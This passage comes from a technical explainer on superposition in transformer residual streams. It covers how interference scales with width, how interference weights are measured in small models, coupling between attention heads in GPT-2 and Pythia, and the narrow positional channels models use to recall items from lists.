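This formula can be derived from the noise in each reading. Interference has a variance of about 4*k*/(3*d*). To keep nearly all the inactive features at zero, the constant must be about $\sqrt{2\ln(N/k)}$ times the noise's standard deviation, and it is also subtracted from every active feature. Longer directions compensate for this subtraction on average, but they overcorrect strong activations and undercorrect weak ones. The remaining mean squared error per active feature is a quarter of the constant squared, and multiplying by the *k* active features gives the formula. Most of the 1/*d* loss therefore comes from errors in the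 strength of active features rather than from inactive features that read as active.

Storing a feature and dropping it give equal loss when *d* is about half of *k* ln(*N*/*k*). Because the second formula is inaccurate near this transition, Guo and colleagues claim only that the critical width is proportional to *k* ln(*N*/*k*), which their experiments confirmed. For 50 active features out of a million, the critical width would be a few hundred, well below the width of any current large model. But at that width, storing a feature is barely better than dropping it. In the same case, reading all million features correctly with a threshold took a width of about 3,200.

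The number of active features, *k*, matters more here than in the earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues found that the loss is roughly proportional to *k* when *k* is between 1 and about 7. Guo and colleagues found that with many active features the loss grows almost as *k*², so doubling *k* requires nearly four times the width to keep the loss the same. Unequal feature frequencies lower the loss but raise the critical width, because rare features are the last to get a direction.

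### Comparison with language models

To test the 1/*d* prediction on real models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a feature whose direction is its row in the unembedding (output) matrix. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion weights.

Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and not squared error. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the derivation. Suppose the last layer produces exactly the right direction for token *i*, the unit vector $w_i/|w_i|$. Token *j* then gets the score $w_i \cdot w_j/|w_i|$, and the loss is

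$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{\,w_i\cdot w_j/|w_i| \;-\; |w_i|}\Big)$$

For small overlaps, this expands into the sum of the overlaps plus half the sum of their squares, both multiplied by $e^{-|w_i|}$. They argue that positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel in the first sum, leaving a remainder that depends on the language but not the width. The squares give the 1/*d* term. If the remainder varied with width, the prediction would change.

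They made three measurements on the output matrices and the text:

- No row of any output matrix had a length near zero, so every token has a direction even though tokens far outnumber dimensions. The average length did not depend much on model size, as the derivation requires.
- The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/*d*. The values were so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line.
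- Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1 for all four tokenizers and four text collections. In the toy model, this value lies in the range where the exponent is 1.

For these models, $d^2/2$ generally exceeds the vocabulary size. In GPT-2 small, $d^2/2$ is about 295,000 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so all the tokens could have small overlaps with one another.

They then evaluated all the models on the four text collections and fitted the losses with $C/d^{\,a}$ plus a constant. All models shared the same factor *C* and exponent *a*, but each combination of family and text collection had its own constant, to allow for the uncertainty that no model can remove. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

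The Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study scaling, gave a similar exponent. Their loss is inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.35 ± 0.02, and the number of weights grows as the width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03. Multiplying these exponents shows that loss is inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.88 ± 0.06. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any explanation of the 0.35 would give the same 0.88.

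### What the match leaves open

The comparison treats tokens as the features. A residual stream also carries properties such as the language of a text or the topic of a sentence, which have no row in the output matrix, so the number of features could be far larger than the vocabulary. It could also be smaller, as with the cities, if many tokens differ along a few shared properties. The three measurements cannot show which.

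The output matrix also reads the stream only at the last step. The overlaps between its rows describe how the model turns the final vector into a prediction, and they give little evidence about interference between an MLP layer and a neuron ten layers later. The evidence is indirect even for the last step, because random rows also have a mean squared cosine of 1/*d*. This measurement therefore cannot show whether training arranged the rows to reduce interference, and nothing links the overlaps in a particular model to that model's loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection between superposition and scaling whose mechanism remains to be established.

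Liu and colleagues also note that larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, so part of the improvement may come from the extra layers. They could not explain why language models show strong superposition without the reversed weight decay that produced it in the toy model, though they suspect the softmax plays a part.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the contributions. They write the loss as

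$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_d}{d} + \frac{c_L}{L} + \text{constant}$$

where τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and *L* is the number of layers. They attribute the 1/*d* term to superposition and the 1/*L* term to layers that each reduce the error a little, independently of one another. The formula fitted both the Pythia and the Chinchilla losses with these exponents held fixed. For Pythia, the width and depth terms rest on only six models, and Liu and Gore call this part of the evidence less conclusive.

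If the formula is right, it gives the share of the loss that a wider stream could remove. For a fixed number of weights, the loss is lowest when the width term is twice the depth term. If model size and training data are also optimally balanced, the width term makes up a third of the loss that further scaling could remove. For Chinchilla, the best shape has about 64 dimensions per layer, and anything from 20 to 180 is nearly as good. GPT-3 has 128. Doubling GPT-3's width and cutting it to 24 layers would lower its oversubscription ratio from 480 to 120, but with the Chinchilla coefficients it would more than double the size-dependent part of the loss.

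Other theories derive the scaling laws from how often features or skills occur in the data, as in the toy model's weak regime, and predict exponents that vary with the data. Liu and Gore cite one such theory, based on the statistics of language, that predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of training data. This matches early training, while later training follows an exponent near 1/3. They suggest that each theory may hold in a different phase of training.

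Fits of this kind can only separate causes that vary independently. Liu and Gore note that they cannot tell the width and depth terms apart in the Farseer models, another family they examined, because width and depth grow in strict proportion. The same problem arises within a layer. In the classic transformer design, doubling the width also doubles the number of neurons and the combined size of the heads, so a loss that falls as 1/*d* could reflect too few neurons as easily as too narrow a stream.

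## Interference measured weight by weight in a small transformer

In a small enough model, researchers can measure whether each connection through the residual stream helps or hurts the model's predictions. These connections are the virtual weights between writers and readers, and superposition distorts both these weights and the readings of single features.

### How overlapping features distort connections

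Suppose an earlier layer writes features along directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ of length 1, and a later component should respond to feature *j* with strength $A_j$. The simplest reading direction for that component adds up the feature directions in those proportions, $b = \sum_j A_j a_j$. Its virtual weight from feature *i* is then

$$b\cdot a_i = A_i + \sum_{j\neq i} A_j\,(a_j\cdot a_i)$$

The sum on the right is zero if the directions are orthogonal. If they overlap, the sum shifts the weights the component should have and gives the component weights from features it should ignore.

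Suppose three features have unit directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ in a plane, 120° apart, and a component should respond equally to features 1 and 2 and ignore feature 3. If its reading direction is $a_1 + a_2$, its virtual weights from the three features are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the weight with the largest magnitude comes from the feature it should ignore. This does no harm when feature 3 is active alone, because a ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, the reading is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and the ReLU outputs zero even though feature 1 is active.

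Researchers at Anthropic call this overlap of connections weight superposition and call the unwanted connections interference weights. Finding the model's true features would not remove the interference weights, because they come from the directions in which the model stores those features.

### Interference weights in a toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) revisited the network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress and recover features. The note is informal, and they ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. They treated the network as a small circuit that copies each feature to its own output. Its virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^\top W$, and a perfect copying circuit would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

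The network had 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, and 20 dimensions. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 should be 1 and the other 9,900 should be 0, which is impossible with 20 dimensions. If all the directions had length 1, the Welch bound implies that the 9,900 unwanted weights would have a typical (root-mean-square) size of at least 0.2.

Olah and colleagues trained the network twice, with different random seeds. The 100 wanted weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the unwanted weights in one run were independent of those in the other. With longer training, the wanted weights agreed perfectly between runs, but the unwanted ones still did not. The unwanted weights therefore depend on where each run happened to place the directions. Josh Batson had earlier seen a similar pattern when he compared two language models for Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*.

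The note considers two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between the observed weight and an ideal weight, roughly the value the connection would have if it did not pass through a narrow layer. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The definitions can disagree. If a connection should have weight 1 but has weight 0.7, comparing it with the ideal gives an interference of −0.3, while the removal test counts the whole weight as real because removing it raises the loss. The removal test also misses any connection that is absent for lack of room, since there is no weight to remove.

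In the copying network, the real weights are large enough to distinguish from interference. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a harder case, a feature for base64 text whose real and interference weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 inputs and 128 outputs in 8 separate blocks. About a tenth of the connections within each block were nonzero, giving about 200 real connections out of 16,384 possible ones. When the network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions, its real and interference weights overlapped too, so no size threshold could separate them.

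Sharing a weight does not always cause interference. Suppose a network stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension and must double both. Multiplying the stored number by 2 doubles either feature, so a single weight handles both without error as long as the features don't occur together.

Interference can also be large without doing much harm. In another experiment, the features came in two sets of 100, and features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between features that never occur together adds no error, so training does little to keep it small.

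### A transformer with its connections written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, no layer normalisation, a width of 256, 4 heads of 64 dimensions, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Of its 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million are in the embedding and unembedding. Its oversubscription ratio is only 5, but its vocabulary is 16 times its width.

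The transformer was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text was 3.38 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary.

Tokens and output scores are easy to interpret, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a network that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output using a larger number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of the 4,096 features reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction, like a neuron, but is usually easier to interpret. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so Turner and colleagues added the remaining error back as a correction that belongs to no feature.

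Without normalisation, every route through the model is a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying the matrices together eliminates the 256-dimensional stream and gives one weight for every pair of endpoints. The 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
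| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output score, through 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to feature, through 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Current and attended token or position to attention score, in 4 heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

There are 331,350,016 virtual weights in total, about 115 times the number of parameters. Together with the error correction, they reproduce the original model's output exactly. But they are not independent, because each table that runs directly through the stream has rank at most 256, and each one that runs through a head has rank at most 64.

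### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. It estimates how far the output probabilities would move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the weight were zero. If *a* lists the amounts that the weight adds to each output score and *p* lists the output probabilities, then

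$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the score of one token *j*, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where *s* is the activation of the source, which for a token is 1 when it is the current token and 0 otherwise.

Because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$, a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose a weight of 2 leads to a token that has a probability of one in a million whenever the source is active. Its effectiveness per occurrence of the source is about 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 that leads to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, 10,000 times as much.

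A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the removal test from the toy study. If the weight leads directly to the score of token *j*, removing it changes the loss on one token by

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw \ \text{ if the next token is } j$$

and by the logarithm alone if the next token is something else. In the example with weight 0.5 and probability 0.2, removal raises the loss by 0.42 when token *j* comes next and lowers it by 0.08 when it does not. If *j* really comes next 20% of the time, the average is a rise of 0.018. The weight helps overall, though it does harm in four cases out of five. Because of such mixed effects, it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight is helpful or harmful.

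No such shortcut exists for weights that lead to features or attention scores. Turner and colleagues therefore computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but estimated helpfulness only for selected examples and samples, using up to a billion tokens.

### "IN" and ACETYLCHOLINE

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three routes contribute to the prediction: the direct route from the current token and its position, the attention heads, and the MLP. The direct route gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

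The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. All 4,096 direct weights from "IN" are computed from its embedding, a vector of 256 numbers, and the fixed output directions, so training can't raise the score of one continuation without also changing the scores of others. If training could set each weight separately, there would be no reason to make this one large.

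The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because other contributions push the score of "utions" far down. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading continuations were also in upper case.

The median size of a virtual weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Most of the weights are therefore fairly large, but only a small minority have much effect on the output.

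This example needs no transcoder, since both ends of the connection are tokens, so errors in the features cannot explain it.

Connections that involve features give a mixed picture:

- One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights lead to the punctuation and character fragments that one would expect, and they are helpful.
- Another responds mostly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.
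- A third is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it depends on position. In fact position reaches the feature by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The weights that matter most are negative ones from other whitespace characters, which keep the feature from responding to them.

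The line-break feature shows that even a model with one layer spends some of its connections cancelling others.

### Totals for the whole model

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring.

| Share of weights kept | Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
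| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | large |

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But when only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was badly degraded. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every step.

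In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful. If the same share is helpful across the whole model, it has about 158 million helpful weights, 55 times its number of parameters.

That count is a poor measure of how many connections training established because they were useful. Among the weights with any effect, about 55% were helpful and 45% harmful, close to the even split that accidental effects would produce. The share of total helpfulness that comes from a few weights is a better measure. Based on the sample, the most helpful 2.4% of all weights account for an estimated 90% of the total, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. These are about 8 million and 45 million weights, or 3 and 16 times the number of parameters.

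Most of the harmful weights are weak. In a separate sample spread evenly across the range of effectiveness, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training puts strong pressure on a harmful weight that often changes the predictions, but very little on one that hardly ever does.

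### What interference costs the model

The random sample also gives a rough estimate of the total harm. The effects of its helpful weights add up to 0.000144 nats and those of its harmful weights to 0.000011, a ratio of 13 to 1. Scaling up to 331 million weights gives about 6 nats of benefit and about 0.5 nats of harm.

The figure of 0.5 is uncertain for two reasons. A few weights account for most of the total, so a different sample could give a noticeably different sum. The effects of removing weights one at a time also don't sum to the effect of removing them together, since weights can duplicate or offset one another. For example, the two position routes to the line-break feature nearly cancel, so removing either one alone could do more harm than removing both.

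A direct measurement would be to remove all the harmful weights at once and record how far the loss falls. Removing the least effective weights doesn't measure this, because it discards both helpful and harmful weights.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, ran something close to the direct test on the harder toy network, which has 128 inputs and 16 dimensions. Their method learns a score for each virtual weight and ranks the weights by score, so that keeping only the top-ranked weights gives a low loss however many are kept. The loss was lower with only the top-ranked weights than with the full set, so the interference weights in this network raise the loss.

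The toy result probably exaggerates the effect. To reproduce the behaviour that Olah and colleagues described, Arora and colleagues had to fix the compressing matrix at its random starting values. Training could therefore adjust only the readers and could not arrange the stored directions to reduce overlap.

Both tests measure only the harm done by existing weights. Sharing the stream may also prevent the model from forming connections that it would have formed in a wider one, and removing weights cannot reveal those. The missing connections could do more harm than the existing weights, but measuring their effect would require training the 331 million weights directly and comparing the losses.

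If the most helpful weights really are separate connections, sharing parameters also has a benefit, because 2.9 million parameters do work that would otherwise take at least 8 million. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, which leaves fewer connections to overlap. According to Turner and colleagues, greater sparsity made these models easier to interpret but less capable. That is consistent with a benefit from dense sharing, though a model with fewer nonzero weights also has fewer parameters to learn with.

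### What one layer leaves open

A one-layer model lacks the situation that the 2021 argument described. Every family of its virtual weights starts at the input tokens or ends at the output scores, and no neuron feeds into a later one. A second layer would add feature-to-feature connections, whose number grows with the square of the number of layers. Deeper models can also clean up the stream or repeat a signal in a later layer, which might reduce interference or add to it.

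The virtual weights are exact because the model has no normalisation. The experiment therefore leaves out the interference that normalisation causes, in which one large contribution to the stream weakens the effect of all the others. The neurons also have no biases, which the toy networks used to suppress small unwanted readings.

The model's loss was still falling when training stopped after one pass through the data, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more training. The toy networks still had unwanted weights at convergence, which suggests that more training would not have eliminated the interference.

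The features are a larger source of doubt. Turner and colleagues found that several transcoder features still responded to unrelated things, and they suspect the same of the four heads. If a feature mixes two meanings, a weight that looks like interference for one may be useful for the other. The correction for the transcoder's error was not scored, so the totals leave out any interference in it.

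Using tokens as units can also make a simple rule look like many connections. Suppose 300 tokens are fragments of upper-case words and the model has learned that upper case follows upper case. Between tokens, this rule takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 weights, all of them helpful. With a single "upper case" feature, it takes 300 weights into the feature and 300 out of it. Turner and colleagues think that removing interference from the current set of units is not enough, and that a better set could make the model much sparser. The excess of helpful weights over parameters may therefore partly reflect their choice of units rather than how much the stream has to carry.

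Applying the same measurements to a large model is impractical for now. Anthropic already trains transcoders with tens of millions of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, about 300,000 times as many as in this model.

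## What the weights of larger models show about sharing the stream

Large models have too many pairs of features to test one by one, but they have far fewer heads and neurons, so researchers can compare the directions each component writes to with the directions every later component reads from. If the components were spread evenly over the stream, these directions would overlap about as much as random ones. They would overlap more if components concentrated on the same directions, and less if components used separate ones.

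### The coupling coefficient

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, made this comparison for seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The map covers every head and neuron, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each pair of a writer and a later reader gets a coupling coefficient,

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where *W* is the writer's output matrix, *R* is the reader's input matrix, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *C* lies between 0 and 1. For pairs of heads, it is the same as the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021.

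For two neurons, *RW* is their virtual weight and *C* is the absolute cosine between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example, neuron A writes along (2, 0, 1) and a later neuron reads along (1, 3, −1). Their virtual weight is 1, and the vectors have lengths √5 and √11, so *C* is 1/√55, or about 0.13.

A head writes along many directions, some more strongly than others. If $q_l$ is the share of its squared weight on output direction *l*, and $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on input direction *k*, then

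$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

where $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a writer divides its weight equally between two perpendicular directions and a reader uses only one of them. Then $C^2$ is 1/2.

This formula gives the overlap expected by chance. The squared cosines between a direction and the *d* axes of the stream add up to 1, so a randomly rotated direction has an average squared cosine of 1/*d* with any fixed direction. The shares add up to 1, so the average of $C^2$ is exactly 1/*d* however the writer and reader distribute their weight. This is about 0.0013 for GPT-2 small and 0.00024 for Pythia-6.9B, which has a width of 4,096.

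If two 64-dimensional heads occupied the same subspace and used all its directions equally, their $C^2$ would be 1/64, which is 12 times the chance level in GPT-2 small.

### Seven models compared with chance

GPT-2 small has 6.3 × 10⁸ candidate pairs and Pythia-6.9B has 1.3 × 10¹¹, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. A head can affect a later head through its keys, its queries or its values, so each pair of heads gets three scores.

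Wang calculated how much $C^2$ would vary if one side of each pair were rotated at random, and called a pair super-coupled if its $C^2$ was at least two standard deviations above 1/*d* and avoidant if it was at least two below. In a randomly initialised model, 2–3% of head pairs fall into each category. The table gives the percentages for trained models, with super-coupled pairs first.

| Model | Candidate pairs, all types | Head to keys | Head to queries | Head to values |
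|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 × 10⁹ | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 5.3 × 10¹⁰ | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

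Averaged over the three columns, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs are far from chance. Heads are therefore not spread evenly over the stream, as some pairs share directions more than chance would predict and others less.

"Far" here is measured in standard deviations, and the overlaps themselves differ less from chance than the word suggests. Wang shows the calculation for one pair of heads in GPT-2 small. If the two heads were orthogonal, they would score 36 standard deviations below chance, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance level. The threshold of two standard deviations therefore corresponds to a $C^2$ only 6% above or below 1/*d*. The trained pair scores 15.7, which makes its $C^2$ about 1.4 times the chance level. We would expect the same overlap if both heads' directions were drawn at random from the same 535 dimensions instead of all 768.

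The median super-coupled pair for keys in GPT-2 small also scores about 16, and the median avoidant pair scores −8. If the standard deviation is similar for those pairs, the avoidant pairs still have nearly 80% of the accidental overlap. Training has reduced interference between these heads without giving them separate parts of the stream.

If a writer's later readers together cover all directions of the stream evenly, its average $C^2$ with them is exactly 1/*d*. The writer can then overlap less with some readers only by overlapping more with others.

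Avoidance is most common for values, and Wang leaves the reason open. Overlap may do more damage there because value matrices have no threshold to filter out interference.

Pairs of neurons are closer to an even spread. GPT-2 small has 140,927 neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected from random directions. These are only 0.02% of its 623 million pairs, and most of the others follow the chance distribution closely. Wang calls the 2,066 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 "wires". Even with chance-level overlap, each neuron picks up a little of what nearly every earlier neuron writes.

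How heads overlap depends on their depth. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 mostly couple with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 couple weakly with one another. Heads in layer 0 couple weakly with those in layers 1 to 7 and strongly with those in layers 10 and 11. Anything layer 0 writes for layer 11 has to stay in the stream through every layer in between.

The choice of measure also affects which pairs of heads stand out. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that the composition score gives too much weight to a head's few strongest directions. Their projection kernel treats a head's 64 directions equally and sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, so identical subspaces score 64 and orthogonal ones score 0. Two random subspaces in GPT-2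 small would score about 5.3 (64²/768). The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.84 to 0.89 over all head pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either measure. The general pattern of overlap is therefore more reliable than a list of the most strongly connected heads.

### Coupling comes before avoidance

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from different stages of training, so Wang could repeat the census over time. At step 1,000 of 143,000, 61% of key pairs and 73% of query pairs in Pythia-160m were already super-coupled and none were avoidant, while 7% of value pairs were avoidant. The avoidant share rose to 17% for keys and 45% for values by step 4,000, and to 27% and 63% by the end of training.

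Pythia-2.8B followed the same order. At step 1,000, about 80% of key and query pairs were super-coupled, and no pairs of any kind were avoidant. By the end of training, half of its value pairs were avoidant.

One would expect this order if heads first learned to use the same few useful directions and training later reduced the overlaps that caused errors. The census cannot confirm this explanation because it records only the geometry of the weights, not the errors.

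### Copying depends on two directions

Wang also used the coupling coefficients to look for directions that many components share. A direction's total coupling is the sum of its $C^2$ with every head's query, key, value and output matrices and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two that carried the most information about position relative to information about tokens. For the Pythia models, which have no matrix of position vectors, Wang used average activations as well as weights to make this choice.

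Wang tested in-context copying, or induction. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", a model that copies will predict "B". Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. GPT-2 small had a loss of 12.56 nats on the first block and 0.25 on the second. After Wang removed the two directions from the stream at every layer, the losses were 12.84 and 11.89, so the drop in loss shrank by 92%.

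| Model | Copying lost, two chosen directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Copying lost, two main activation directions | Copying lost, two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 1.6 | 87% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 83% | 3.4 | 89% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 82% | 1.3 | 87% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 96% | 8.1 | 42% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% | 9.7 | 78% | 0.2% |
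| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 8.6 | 85% | 0.2% |

In these six models, removing two directions destroyed 82–96% of copying, while removing two random ones had almost no effect. In Pythia-6.9B, two directions are 0.05% of the residual stream's width. Wang excluded GPT-Neo because removing random directions destroyed most of its copying.

The rise in loss on ordinary text weakens the conclusion that these directions specifically serve copying. A rise of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 4, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. The Pythia models had stopped working as language models, so it is unsurprising that they also lost the ability to copy. The evidence is better for GPT-2 small and large, where the loss on the first random block barely changed.

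The experiment also shows only that copying needs these two directions, not that they are enough. A head that copies a token must write which token it was, and two dimensions could not represent a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with useful precision.

It is unclear how much use of the stream is concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2 small, Wang's total coupling fell smoothly from one direction to the next, with no small group standing apart. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), however, describes a few "highway" dimensions that attention layers use repeatedly throughout the model. These are individual coordinates of the stream, some of which stand out because of the Adam training algorithm, whereas Wang's total does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

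### Narrow channels between heads

Two years earlier, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had found narrow channels between particular heads of GPT-2 small. They started from a known mechanism for completing text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A late "mover" head copies a name from earlier in the text, and several "inhibition" heads steer its attention away from the repeated name.

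The composition scores of whole heads were too noisy to identify these connections. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's 768 × 768 matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for the head's parts. Removing the best-matching part from an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%.

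Such a part can write only along a line. When Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with a point on that line, moving the point one way steered the mover head away from the first name, and moving it the other way steered the head away from the second. The signal therefore encodes a name's position in the list, not the name itself. They found a similar two-dimensional channel for marking repeated tokens, but no such channel for the connections into keys that they examined.

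Other work on GPT-2 supports this finding. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used attention scores on actual prompts to identify low-dimensional signals between heads, and found that these signals affect the model's performance on the same task. *Beyond Components* (2025) found that most heads respond strongly along only a few of their directions.

### Losing items from a list

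One dimension is enough to separate two names, but longer lists need more dimensions. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that name *N* objects to buy and then repeat all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects, and its accuracy fell as the list grew.

They then set the three most important parts of the inhibition heads, which span a three-dimensional space, to thousands of different combinations of values. For each combination, they recorded which object the mover head attended to most. The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. Each added object shrank the regions of the others, and at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented.

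Setting the three parts to a point in the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, the edited model's accuracy was about 51%, roughly the same as the unedited model's with four. The edit often improved accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but the improvement shrank for the longest lists.

These failures have two causes. The shrinking regions limit the available space. The unedited model also often used the space it had incorrectly, since it failed a third of the time with three objects, when the regions were large. The edit corrected this by using the position of the right answer, which the model would otherwise have had to compute.

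Neither cause implies that the stream was full. The channel used three of the 768 dimensions, and the architecture allowed training to use more. Larger models also did better, and Pythia-6.9B performed well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the problem would persist with further scaling.

### Later work on list recall

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a related weakness in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model a list of facts such as "Ann loves pie" and asked about one. To see how a model finds the answer, they replaced the stream vector at the last token with the vector from a different prompt and checked which fact the model picked.

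In lists of 20 facts, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models often picked a fact near the right position. The models also relied on two other signals to compensate, one that carries the name in the question and one that points directly to the answer. A crowded channel therefore need not cause a failure if the model can get the same information another way.

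The positional channel stays narrow in larger models. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096. They found that the subspace its heads use for order of mention usually has two or three dimensions, however many items the text contains.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) measured the average change in the stream when a question switched from the first fact in a list to the second. Adding such a change, as a vector, to the stream for a question about a new list made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, compared with 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The vectors for different positions in the list lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, where those for later positions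 are closer together.

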